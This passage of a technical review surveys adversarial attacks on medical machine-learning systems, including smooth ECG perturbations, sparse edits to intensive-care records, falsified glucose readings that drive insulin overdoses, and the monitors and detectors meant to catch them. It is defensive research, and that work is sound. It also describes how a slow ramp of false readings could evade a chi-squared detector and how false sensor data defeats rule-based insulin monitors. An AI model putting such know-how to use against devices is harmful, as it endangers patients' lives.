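Two specialists, one of them an expert in heart rhythms, then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals. On average, they put both recordings in the same class in 246.5 of the pairs, so the attack had rarely changed what the trace meant to a doctor. In a second test, they tried to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smoothed attack, where guessing would give 50%. On the smoothed attack, the rhythm expert's score of 65% is unlikely to be luck, but the other specialist's 59% could be. The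 smoothed recordings are therefore not quite "indistinguishable" from the originals, at least when a rhythm expert can compare the two, though a doctor in a clinic would usually see only the altered trace.

*ECGadv* (2019) supports the emphasis on smoothness. Most participants found changes less noticeable when the attack minimised their roughness than when it minimised the straight-line distance from the original. Cardiologists also classified 12 original traces and 36 altered versions, and gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original.

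Han and colleagues also tested whether their adversarial examples were rare accidents. They made 1,000 versions of one altered recording, each time adding random noise and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them. The same procedure produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. A little extra noise from the equipment would therefore not reliably undo the attack.

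The attacker needs the network's weights and a way to alter the recording before the network receives it. Medical Xpress (2020), in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack*, reported that the researchers thought this would be difficult with a real device. *ECGadv* considers an attacker who changes the stored file and one who adds a physical signal during recording, which leaves no trace of digital tampering. Han and colleagues recommend technology to certify that nobody has changed the data since the device recorded it. This would protect against changes to the stored file, but not against a signal added during recording.

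Newer networks remain vulnerable to smooth attacks. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, tested one on a network that reads standard 12-lead hospital ECGs. They measured the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the diagnoses and equals 1 for a perfect network.

| Defence | F1, untouched ECGs | F1, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
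| CardioDefense (removes noise) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

A median filter, which smooths the trace, barely helped because the attack was already smooth. The noise remover made the results worse. CPR, the researchers' own defence, trains the network to separate the waves of the heartbeat from the background. It matched randomised smoothing but needed only one pass through the network. Adversarial training did best and barely reduced performance on untouched ECGs, but in this experiment the defender knew exactly which attack to expect.

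### Sparse changes to intensive-care records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, studied a network that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each record was a table of 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that reads the hours in order and carries information from each hour to the next. Its AUC was 91%.

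The researchers wanted to find the measurements where a small error would do the most harm, so that staff could check them more carefully. An attack that changed every entry slightly would have told them little. It might also have given the patient signs of a disease they never had. So they looked for an attack that changed few entries:

$$\min_{\tilde{X}}\ \max\Big(Z_{y}(\tilde{X}) - Z_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{X}),\ -\kappa\Big) + \lambda\,\|\tilde{X}-X\|_1$$

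Here $X$ is the original table, $\tilde{X}$ the altered one, $y$ the network's original prediction and $\tilde{y}$ the prediction the attacker wants. The first term is the Carlini–Wagner penalty. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. At each step, the method reduces the size of every change by $\lambda$ and sets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, for example, changes of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20 become 0, 0 and 0.15. After many steps, only the entries with the greatest effect on the prediction still differ from the original.

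By altering only 3% of the entries (about 27 of 912), the attack changed the forecast to death for more than half of the patients whom the network had correctly predicted would survive. No entry changed by more than 15% of its measurement's range in the data, and the average change was below 2%. If sodium values in the data span 25 mmol/L, the largest allowed change is just under 4 mmol/L, which could pass for ordinary variation. Changing a forecast from death to survival was harder.

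To rank the measurements, Sun and colleagues calculated a susceptibility score for each measurement $j$:

$$S_j = \sum_{i=1}^{48}\Big(\max_k |\Delta X_{ijk}|\Big)\cdot p_{ij}$$

For hour $i$, the first factor is the largest change the attack made to that measurement in any patient $k$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of patients for whom it made a change. The highest scores were as follows:

| Rank | Survival changed to death | Death changed to survival |
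|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | Blood pH (0.54) |

Temperature scored 0.05 or less in both directions. The exact order at the top of the left column means little, because the scores varied by about 0.13 between repetitions of the experiment. A single unusual patient can also raise the score, because it uses the largest change in any patient.

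The attack mostly changed recent hours. Carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose were most sensitive at the moment of prediction, whereas breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be most sensitive earlier. Sun and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the LSTM's memory, which retains recent events better. Their data preparation may also have contributed. Half of the patients had at most 32 hours of data, and they filled the start of each short record with a placeholder. For these patients, at least the first 16 hours contained no measurements to attack.

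Laboratories don't test albumin every hour, so Sun and colleagues filled in missing values with the patient's average. An attacker who edits the finished table can change just one of these filled-in values. Someone who can only falsify test results cannot, because one false result would also shift the average and with it every filled-in value. The 3% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can edit the table just before it enters the network.

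Sun and colleagues did not require the altered records to obey physiology, and some of the most sensitive measurements are tightly linked. Blood pH depends on bicarbonate and carbon dioxide through the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{[\text{HCO}_3^-]}{0.03 \times \text{PaCO}_2}$$

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, blood pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises only the carbon dioxide to 50, the pH should fall to 7.30, and a program could flag a record that still shows 7.40. The check would have to allow some error, since real results may come from blood samples taken hours apart. An attacker who knows the equation relating these three values can also change the pH to match, but must then alter more entries.

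### Changing a patient's history

Many hospital records are lists of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A code is either present or absent, so an attacker has to add, delete or replace codes rather than change a value slightly.

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack on networks that make predictions from patients' visit histories. LAVA finds a small number of changes that a person is unlikely to notice. It chooses them using a saliency map, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to each entry, together with the network's attention weights, which determine how much each visit and code contributes. The attack cut the area under the network's precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores the share of patients who have the condition.

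Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the attack on RETAIN, a network with attention weights for both visits and diagnoses. Its accuracy in predicting death on MIMIC-III fell from 81% to 43%. On a Chinese dataset with 62 features per patient, its accuracy in predicting high blood pressure fell from 73% to 44%. RETAIN's designers built it to read the most recent visit first and give recent visits more influence, as a doctor might, so recent visits are probably the best targets, like the final hours in intensive care.

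LAVA needs access to the network's internals, which an outsider seldom has. *MedAttacker* (2021) presents a black-box attack, which it describes as more realistic, on networks that predict health risks from a series of visits. *SurvAttack* (2024) extends black-box attacks to survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death. It uses a medical ontology, a map of how diagnoses relate to each other, to guide changes to the codes. Replacing one code with a closely related one is less likely to arouse suspicion than adding an unrelated disease. In either case, the attacker must be able to edit the patient's history, which a billing clerk may be better placed to do than a hacker.

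### How much plausibility costs the attacker

A rule that forbids some changes can't help an attacker if the limit on the size of each change stays the same, since every permitted attack was already available. How much it hinders the attacker depends on the rule. In the linear risk score with 100 measurements, an attacker who changed each one by 0.1 standard deviations raised the predicted risk from 38% to 62%. If only 40 measurements can be changed, the same limit allows the attacker to raise the risk to about 48%. To reach 62% again, the attacker must change each of the 40 by 0.25 standard deviations. For blood pressure, that is 5 mmHg instead of 2, which a clinician would probably still accept.

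Researchers have several ways to enforce such rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses a version of PGD adapted to rules about the data, and a search method called MOEVA, which looks for small changes that cause a wrong prediction and penalises every broken rule. An attacker can also run an ordinary attack and then repair the result to fit the rules.

At least for ECGs, it matters whether the limits on a perturbation are enforced during the search or by filtering afterwards. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) designed a universal perturbation for ECGs. They argue that the usual limit of 10 microvolts is too small for one pattern to work on everyone, because heartbeats differ so much between people. They allowed changes of 100 microvolts in some leads and 200 in others, but required the pattern to be smooth and to contain only frequencies below 15 Hz. On the network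 used to compute the pattern, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when they enforced the limits during the search and 80% when they filtered the pattern afterwards. On a second network with a different architecture, enforcing the limits during the search gave 58%, against 17% for filtering afterwards. On a third, filtering afterwards did slightly better, at 35% against 31%.

The two versions also used different methods to compute the pattern, so the comparison is imperfect. Jia and Liao did not test an unrestricted pattern of the same size, so the results don't measure how much the plausibility requirement alone weakened the attack.

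The change was large enough that the network may have read the altered trace correctly, which raises a further doubt about what this experiment measured. In about 90% of the successful attacks, the pattern made the network diagnose a heart attack by raising the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike. Doctors look for the same sign and require a rise of roughly 100 to 200 microvolts for the diagnosis. Jia and Liao describe the result as a forgery meant to deceive doctors as well, which makes it closer to a pasted-in tumour than to the attack by Han and colleagues.

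The most detailed set of medical rules for tabular data comes from a preprint by an independent researcher. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from 182,630 responses to a US health survey. Liu wrote 247 rules, for example that a pregnant patient must be female and aged 15 to 50, and a program repaired altered answers that broke them.

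Average success rates across seven budgets ranged from 33% for FGSM to 65% for AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. These averages overstate the attacks' success because they include budgets as large as 2, enough to replace any answer with its opposite on the scale of −1 to 1. The lowest success rates, which are more relevant to a careful attacker, ranged from 18% to 37% depending on the method. Liu did not run the attacks without the rules, so this study cannot show how much the rules reduced success either. The headline claim of 97.6% success in producing plausible records is also misleading. It refers to the 41 of 42 combinations of attack and budget that passed an initial check of the permitted ranges, not to the share of individual records that a doctor would accept.

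Some of the rules would reject real patients. One limits systolic blood pressure to 140 mmHg in people under 60, although many people with high blood pressure exceed it. Another requires every diabetic to have a glucose level well above average, which excludes those whose treatment works. A hospital that used these rules to screen its inputs would flag such patients' records as attacks.

Plausible attacks can also serve as training data. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) applies realistic changes to borderline ECGs from children with congenital heart disease, then trains a network on both the original and altered versions. But training on plausible changes alone may leave a network vulnerable to cruder ones. When Jia and Liao trained a network on attacks that used their smooth ECG pattern, it withstood 3% of ordinary PGD attacks, while a network trained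 on PGD examples withstood 90% of attacks with the smooth pattern.

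## Falsified glucose readings and the monitors on insulin delivery

In intensive care, a doctor who receives a wrong forecast can still examine the patient, but a wrong glucose forecast can trigger an insulin dose within minutes, often at home with no clinician nearby. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high (hyperglycaemia), which does most of its damage slowly, while too much drives glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause a coma or death the same day.

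### From a false reading to an overdose

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, describe the kind of system at risk. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, takes a reading every five minutes and sends it to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app passes the reading to a network in the cloud, which forecasts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then calculates an insulin dose from the forecast. Once the patient approves the dose, a pump delivers it.

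A simple rule for the dose looks like this:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{forecast glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{\text{fall in glucose per unit of insulin}}$$

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and their true glucose is steady at 85 mg/dL. The app should suggest no insulin. If a false high reading pushes the forecast to 210 mg/dL, the app suggests 2.5 units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, which exceeds the patient's actual level. The liver releases sugar to resist such a fall, but a drop of only 15 mg/dL would bring the patient to about 70 mg/dL, where hypoglycaemia begins.

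A second false reading may do little further harm. Insulin keeps working for hours, and a well-designed app subtracts the insulin still active when it calculates a new dose, so a repeated forecast of 210 would produce no further dose. To do more harm, an attacker has to report even higher glucose or wait for the earlier insulin to wear off.

The patient's approval is a weak safeguard because the patient usually sees the same false number. A finger-prick test would expose it, but many people wear a sensor to avoid finger pricks, so wrong readings can go unnoticed for a long time. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites the recall of a batch of sensors that reported falsely low values and left patients with high glucose for days. Reports linked the fault to 736 severe adverse events and 7 deaths. Nobody had attacked those sensors, but the case is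 direct evidence that wrong readings harm patients.

### Searching for readings that mislead the forecast

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested such an attack on a stand-in for DreaMed Advisor Pro, a commercial app that recommends insulin doses. The app's algorithm is secret, so they used a published forecasting network, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a stretch of past data forwards and backwards. On unaltered data, its forecasts were typically off by 18 mg/dL at 30 minutes ahead and 32 mg/dL at 60 minutes ahead.

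The data came from OhioT1DM, a public collection of records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, six released in 2018 and six in 2020. Each person contributed eight weeks of sensor and finger-prick readings, along with records of meals, insulin doses, heart rate and sleep. That gives roughly 10,000 time points per person for training and 2,500 for testing. The 2024 study tested the attack only on data from the 2020 group, using one network for each of the six patients and a seventh trained on all of them. The 2025 study extended the attack to the other six.

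The attacker wants the network to forecast high glucose for a patient whose glucose is normal or low. The researchers assume that this attacker can change the sensor readings through known flaws in Bluetooth, and can read but not change the patient's meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results on a compromised phone. They also assume that the pump and the cloud server are secure, and that the attacker knows neither the network's structure nor its training data.

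They used URET (Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit) to find the false readings. The user gives it a benign record, a list of permitted edits (such as raising or replacing a reading) and rules for a valid result. URET then tries sequences of edits and ranks them with a loss function. To compare candidates, the attacker needs forecasts from the network or a close copy, which may be hard to get when each patient has a personal network.

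The researchers restricted false readings to 125–499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180–499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds above which glucose counts as high, and 499 mg/dL was the highest reading in the data. Unlike a perturbation budget, these lower limits force large changes. For example, a true reading of 60 mg/dL after a meal has to rise by at least 120 mg/dL.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the patients in the 2020 group, whom the researchers numbered from 0 to 5.

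| Change in the diagnosis | When | Lowest success | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to high | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Normal to high | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low to high | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low to high | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

The attack succeeded more often on fasting patients, which Elnawawy and colleagues attribute to the smaller change it had to make. The forecast also has to rise less, since 126 mg/dL already counts as high for these patients.

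If the sensor reports 180 or more, a good forecaster should predict high glucose. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from falsifying the readings, and a forecaster without a neural network might have been fooled too. It is more surprising that, after meals, the attack on patient 2 failed more than half the time, even though the attacker could report any glucose level from 180 to 499.

The success rates are also a poor measure of harm. Under the dosing rule above, a forecast of 130 would add half a unit of insulin and a forecast of 210 would add 2.5 units, but each counts as one success for a fasting patient. The researchers did not simulate any doses, so their warning of a potentially fatal overdose is an inference from the forecasts.

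### Why some patients are harder to attack

In 2024, the researchers suggested that patients with a richer history had more robust networks. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues sorted the 12 patients by how much damage the attack did over time, into three less vulnerable patients and nine more vulnerable ones. Two of the three less vulnerable patients had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their benign data. A network trained mostly on normal glucose readings may tend to forecast a return to normal, which would reduce the effect of a false high reading.

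That explanation is plausible, but it is based on very few patients, and nobody has tested it by changing the mix of readings in the training data. Vulnerability also depends on the patient's true glucose. Patient 3 was the hardest to attack when glucose was actually low, yet the 2025 study placed this patient in the more vulnerable group. A false high forecast is most dangerous when glucose is already low, so a single label for each patient may hide how vulnerable they are when an attack would be most dangerous.

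### What happens with a real sensor

The system in these experiments combines parts that commercial products do not yet combine. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) lists five diabetes apps that use machine learning and are authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of them, d-Nav, predicts insulin doses. But the automated insulin delivery systems then on the market, which adjust the pump themselves, did not use machine learning. Some calculated doses with model-predictive control, which uses equations to predict how glucose will respond. Mitra and colleagues expected these systems to use machine learning soon.

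An evasion attack designed for a neural network would not carry over directly to these systems, but a false glucose reading would. Bird and colleagues showed this in September 2026 on a laboratory bench, with a commercial glucose sensor and a simulated patient. Two pumps mixed a glucose solution to match the simulated patient's glucose, updated it every minute and passed it over the sensor. The sensor's readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source program that sets insulin doses with fixed equations. The dose then changed the simulated patient's glucose.

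When the researchers falsified the sensor's output to show high glucose, OpenAPS increased the insulin. The average gap between the reported and true glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. The attack lapsed occasionally, and the readings briefly dropped to the true value before rising again. Sensors of this kind normally shut themselves off when readings change too quickly or look anomalous, but this one stayed active, possibly because the attacker altered the values after the sensor had checked them.

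This is stronger evidence of danger than the OhioT1DM results because the attack worked on a real sensor and a real dosing program responded to it. However, the test covered only one virtual adult and one 60-gram meal, with three repetitions. The researchers reported the flaw to the manufacturer.

Earlier attacks on insulin equipment targeted the pump. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used an unencrypted radio link to deliver potentially lethal doses from at least 20 metres away. In 2019 the FDA warned about weaknesses in these systems, and manufacturers have recalled some products for security reasons. When Elnawawy and colleagues published their study in 2024, nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system.

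### Why risk assessments miss the glucose sensor

Manufacturers can look for such weaknesses before they sell a device, but the company that makes the app seldom makes the sensor. DreaMed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor from different companies, and each patient chooses their own combination of sensor, phone and pump, but the usual risk assessment methods examine one component at a time.

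Suppose an attacker can alter the readings from a patient's glucose meter but can only read the data on the patient's phone. The flaw in the phone looks minor when assessed separately, but it lets the attacker see recent meals and insulin doses, then use the flaw in the meter to substitute false readings that fit them. Elnawawy and colleagues compared several methods using the glucose system as their example.

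| Method | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Scores threats to web applications | How a flaw in one device endangers the whole system |
| STRIDE | Sorts threats into six types | Differences between ways of altering data, all of which it files under "tampering" |
| FMEA | Works through how each component could fail | How a false reading spreads to the forecast |
| CVSS | Scores the severity of software flaws | That an outage can kill a patient but only annoys a web user |
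| FDA guidance of the time | Covers devices connected to IT networks | Physical interference with a meter, which needs no network |

They also found that more than 80% of manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning either published no information about a security assessment or used an inadequate method. A year later, Mitra and colleagues put the figure at over 65% of devices and noted that recent documents mention security more often. A company may have done more than its public summary describes, so these figures do not directly measure how secure the devices are.

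In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present a tool that examines the connected devices during design. It extracts the technologies a device uses from its documents, looks up known flaws in a public database, and uses a large language model to work out how each flaw could let false data reach the network. They tried it on five FDA-cleared devices, including d-Nav. The documents supported every technology the tool named, and 63.2% of the flaws it retrieved were relevant. Its attack scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, but a language model judged the attack steps, which makes that figure less reliable. None of these measures shows how many real flaws the tool missed.

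### Rules about unsafe doses

Even a thorough assessment will leave some flaws, so researchers have also worked on catching dangerous doses before the pump delivers them. A safety monitor checks insulin commands against the patient's state and flags commands that could cause harm, even ones an anomaly detector would treat as normal.

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote twelve such rules for artificial pancreas systems, another name for automated insulin delivery. The rules depend on the patient's glucose, whether it is rising or falling, and whether the amount of active insulin is growing. For example:

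- If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, any command except stopping insulin is unsafe.
- If glucose is below the target and falling, increasing insulin is unsafe.
- If glucose is above the target, stopping insulin is unsafe.

A program can apply the rules directly, but they are blunt. Many commands that break a rule do no harm, and some harmful commands break none. A network trained on examples can learn finer distinctions, although it may also learn patterns that a small change to the input can exploit. The researchers combined the two by adding the rules to the network's loss function:

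$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{ex}} + w\,\Big|\,y_t - I(\text{command breaks a rule})\Big|$$

Here $\text{loss}_{\text{ex}}$ is the ordinary loss, which compares the network's output $y_t$ with what happened to the patient in the training data. This output runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. $I$ is 1 if the command breaks any of the twelve rules and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets how much the rules count.

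Suppose $w$ is 0.5, the patient's glucose is 65, and the controller keeps insulin running. This breaks the first rule above, so $I$ is 1. If the network outputs 0.2, the extra penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it outputs 0.9, the extra penalty is only 0.05. Over many examples, training pushes the network towards answers that agree with the rules, unless the data strongly support a different answer. After training, the network runs without the rules, but engineers can still use them to check its answers.

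The researchers tested the monitors on 20 simulated patients and two insulin controllers, OpenAPS and a simpler basal-bolus program. They ran 8,800 simulations for each controller and compared a plain network, which has no memory, with an LSTM that reads the last 30 minutes of data. The F1 scores without any noise or attack were as follows:

| Monitor | OpenAPS | Basal-bolus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
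| Plain network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Plain network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules helped the plain network and hurt the LSTM. One possible reason is that a command can break a rule without causing harm, so the two parts of the loss conflict. The LSTM had already learned most of what the rules could add and had more performance to lose. The researchers write that the rules improved robustness without sacrificing accuracy, but this overstates the LSTM's results.

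They then added random noise of up to one standard deviation to the monitors' inputs, but only to the sensor data. They also used FGSM, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.2, to alter both the sensor data and the insulin commands. In one example, a tiny FGSM change switched a monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100% confidence.

The researchers measured the share of a monitor's classifications that changed, which they called the robustness error. Among monitors trained without rules, FGSM caused larger errors than noise, and the LSTM had larger errors than the plain network. Training with the rules cut the robustness error by up to 22.2% on average under noise and up to 54.2% under FGSM. In a black-box version of the attack, where the attacker trained a surrogate network, the ordinary LSTM's error stayed below 23%, about half its level under the white-box attack.

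The rules also improved the F1 scores under attack. This makes the result more convincing, because a low robustness error alone could come from a monitor that labels every input "safe" and so never changes its output. But the researchers did not try PGD or any other attack stronger than FGSM.

### When the monitor trusts the sensor

The rules have a more basic weakness against the attack on OhioT1DM, because the medical knowledge in them helps to judge a command only when the monitor has accurate data on the patient's state. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 65 and the attacker reports 210. The rule for glucose below 70 no longer applies, and none of the twelve rules forbids increasing insulin when glucose is above the target, so the monitor allows the overdose. If the controller stopped the insulin, which is what the patient needs, the monitor would flag that as unsafe.

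*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) predicts glucose levels and, when it expects them to leave the safe range, replaces the controller's commands with safer ones. It also builds medical knowledge into the predictions by penalising forecasts in which glucose changes faster than a set limit. In simulations it prevented harm in 92.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for a method that used only rules and 52.7% for one that used only data.

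The improvement matters because shutting off the pump leaves the patient without insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. But these results concern faults and attacks in the controller. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are genuine or that a separate detector has already caught any false ones. They also assume that attackers cannot tamper with KnowSafe, and suggest placing it inside the pump to make tampering harder.

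In *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns*, Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022) collected 225,780 log entries from the insulin pumps and glucose monitors of 34 children and 13 adults at two clinics in Israel. None of these patients had been attacked, so the researchers built a model that predicts how a patient's glucose responds to insulin, with nearly 90% accuracy, and used it to generate logs of overdoses and underdoses. They detected altered doses from patterns in how glucose and insulin changed together over time.

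Several standard classifiers could detect the attacks from these patterns. Overdoses were easier to detect than underdoses, by more than 25% in AUC, plausibly because glucose often runs high in people with diabetes, so the effect of a missing dose resembles their usual readings. Attacks on children were harder to detect than attacks on adults. Separate models for children and adults worked best for overdoses, while a single model for everyone worked best for underdoses. The main reason for caution is that the data were synthetic, so a detector could have learned quirks of the glucose model that would not appear in a real attack.

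Checking the glucose readings themselves is a separate problem. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues trained statistical detectors on the OhioT1DM readings. Emre Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, used a model of the body instead. Their detector uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from earlier readings and a set of equations, then corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. A chi-squared test raises an alarm when the gap between prediction and reading is too large for ordinary noise. For a single reading, the test amounts to comparing

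$$g_t = \frac{(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

with a threshold, where $y_t$ is the reading, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction and $\sigma$ the usual size of the error.

If the usual error is 10 mg/dL, a jump from 85 to 180 gives a score of about 90, far above the 3.84 that only 5% of benign readings would exceed. In the OhioT1DM attack, URET limited each value but not the change between readings, so a test like this might catch many of the false readings when they begin. An attacker who raises the readings by 5 mg/dL at a time would need 19 readings, or about an hour and a half, to go from 85 to 180. Each step would be smaller than the usual error, and the filter would partly adjust to the false values. An unlogged meal can produce a similar climb, so a detector strict enough to catch the slow attack is likely to flag real meals too.

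## Detectors that read the network's internal features and explanations

The chi-squared test on glucose relies on equations that predict the next reading. No comparable equations predict the next pixel in a photograph of a retina, so researchers who screen images mostly use the victim model itself. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called features, and the final layer turns the last list into a diagnosis. An attack that is invisible in the pixels must still change the last features a good deal to change the diagnosis, so it may be easier to detect there than in the image.

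Ma and colleagues tested this idea in what they believed was the first study of attack detection on medical images. They found it unusually easy both to attack medical networks and to detect the attacks.

### How small the change can be

Like Finlayson and colleagues, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for each of the retinal, chest and skin tasks and made white-box attacks on it. They then varied the perturbation budget. Besides FGSM, PGD and their version of Carlini–Wagner, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is roughly PGD without the random start. With a budget of ε = 1/255, accuracy fell as follows:

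| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.04% | 0% | 0.2% |

A change of 1/255 is one grey level, or half of one if the budget applies to the scale from −1 to 1 the researchers used for their images. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store half a grey level, so an attacker might have to alter the image after the software opens the file.

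Networks with more diagnostic classes were easier to fool. At a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% on a chest network with two classes, 10.1% on one with three and 3.0% on one with four.

Ma and colleagues contrast these budgets with those for everyday photographs, where attacks often need more than 8/255. The comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for photographs is for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, whereas the medical attacks only had to produce any wrong class. This difference probably explains some of the gap.

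One of the two reasons they give for the rest is texture. They mapped the pixels that most influenced the loss and found that these covered a much larger area in some medical images than in photographs, which gives small changes more places to act. They consider this only a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

The reason the paper stresses more is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was built to sort photographs into a thousand classes, but here it has to choose between only two. The paper plots the loss as images are moved step by step in the attack direction and in a second direction computed from surrogate models. The loss rises very steeply around the medical images and stays fairly flat around the photographs.

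A steep loss is nearly the same thing as the vulnerability, though, and it does not show that network size is the cause. A direct test would train smaller networks on the same images and attack those. A benchmark by Dong and colleagues offers a hint, because it used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. PGD at 1/255 left ResNet-18 with 21.3% accuracy on retinal images and 38.4% on skin images. But the datasets were different, and the networks were only 71.3% and 64.9% accurate before the attack, so the smaller drop in accuracy may have little to do with size.

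### Density and dimension

To detect the attacks, Ma and colleagues first tried two published ways of turning features into an anomaly score. Kernel density measures how crowded the surroundings of an input are. It compares the input's features with those of training images from the class that the network has just assigned:

$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

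Here $z(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $X_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. Suppose the healthy class has three training images and $\sigma$ is 1. A benign input whose features are at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from theirs has a density of (0.78 + 0.37 + 0.37)/3, or about 0.51. An attacked input at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.01. The network may be just as confident that the attacked input is healthy, but that input's features are far from those of the healthy training images.

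Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points lie along a line, a circle of twice the radius contains about twice as many of them. On a flat surface it contains four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. LID estimates $d$ from the distances to the $n$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

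where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. With four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7, which is rough because the sample is so small. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The expectation is that benign data vary in relatively few directions, and that an attack pushes the input off in others, where all its neighbours are about equally far away.

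Kernel density gave one number per image, from a late layer, while LID gave one for every layer. In both cases, a logistic regression turned the output into a score. The researchers also tried two detectors that were not based on a theory of what makes an input abnormal. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to separate attacked from benign images using the raw features of the second-last layer. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, did the same with quantised features, which are rounded to a few levels.

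### Nearly perfect scores

Ma and colleagues attacked every test image that the network had classified correctly, trained the detectors on about 80% of the results and tested them on the rest. These are the AUCs for FGSM and PGD:

| Detector | Retina, FGSM | Retina, PGD | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
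| LID | 94.2% | 99.5% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 64.8% | 92.7% |
| Raw features | 99.97% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Quantised features | 98.9% | 99.9% | 87.6% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 95.5% |

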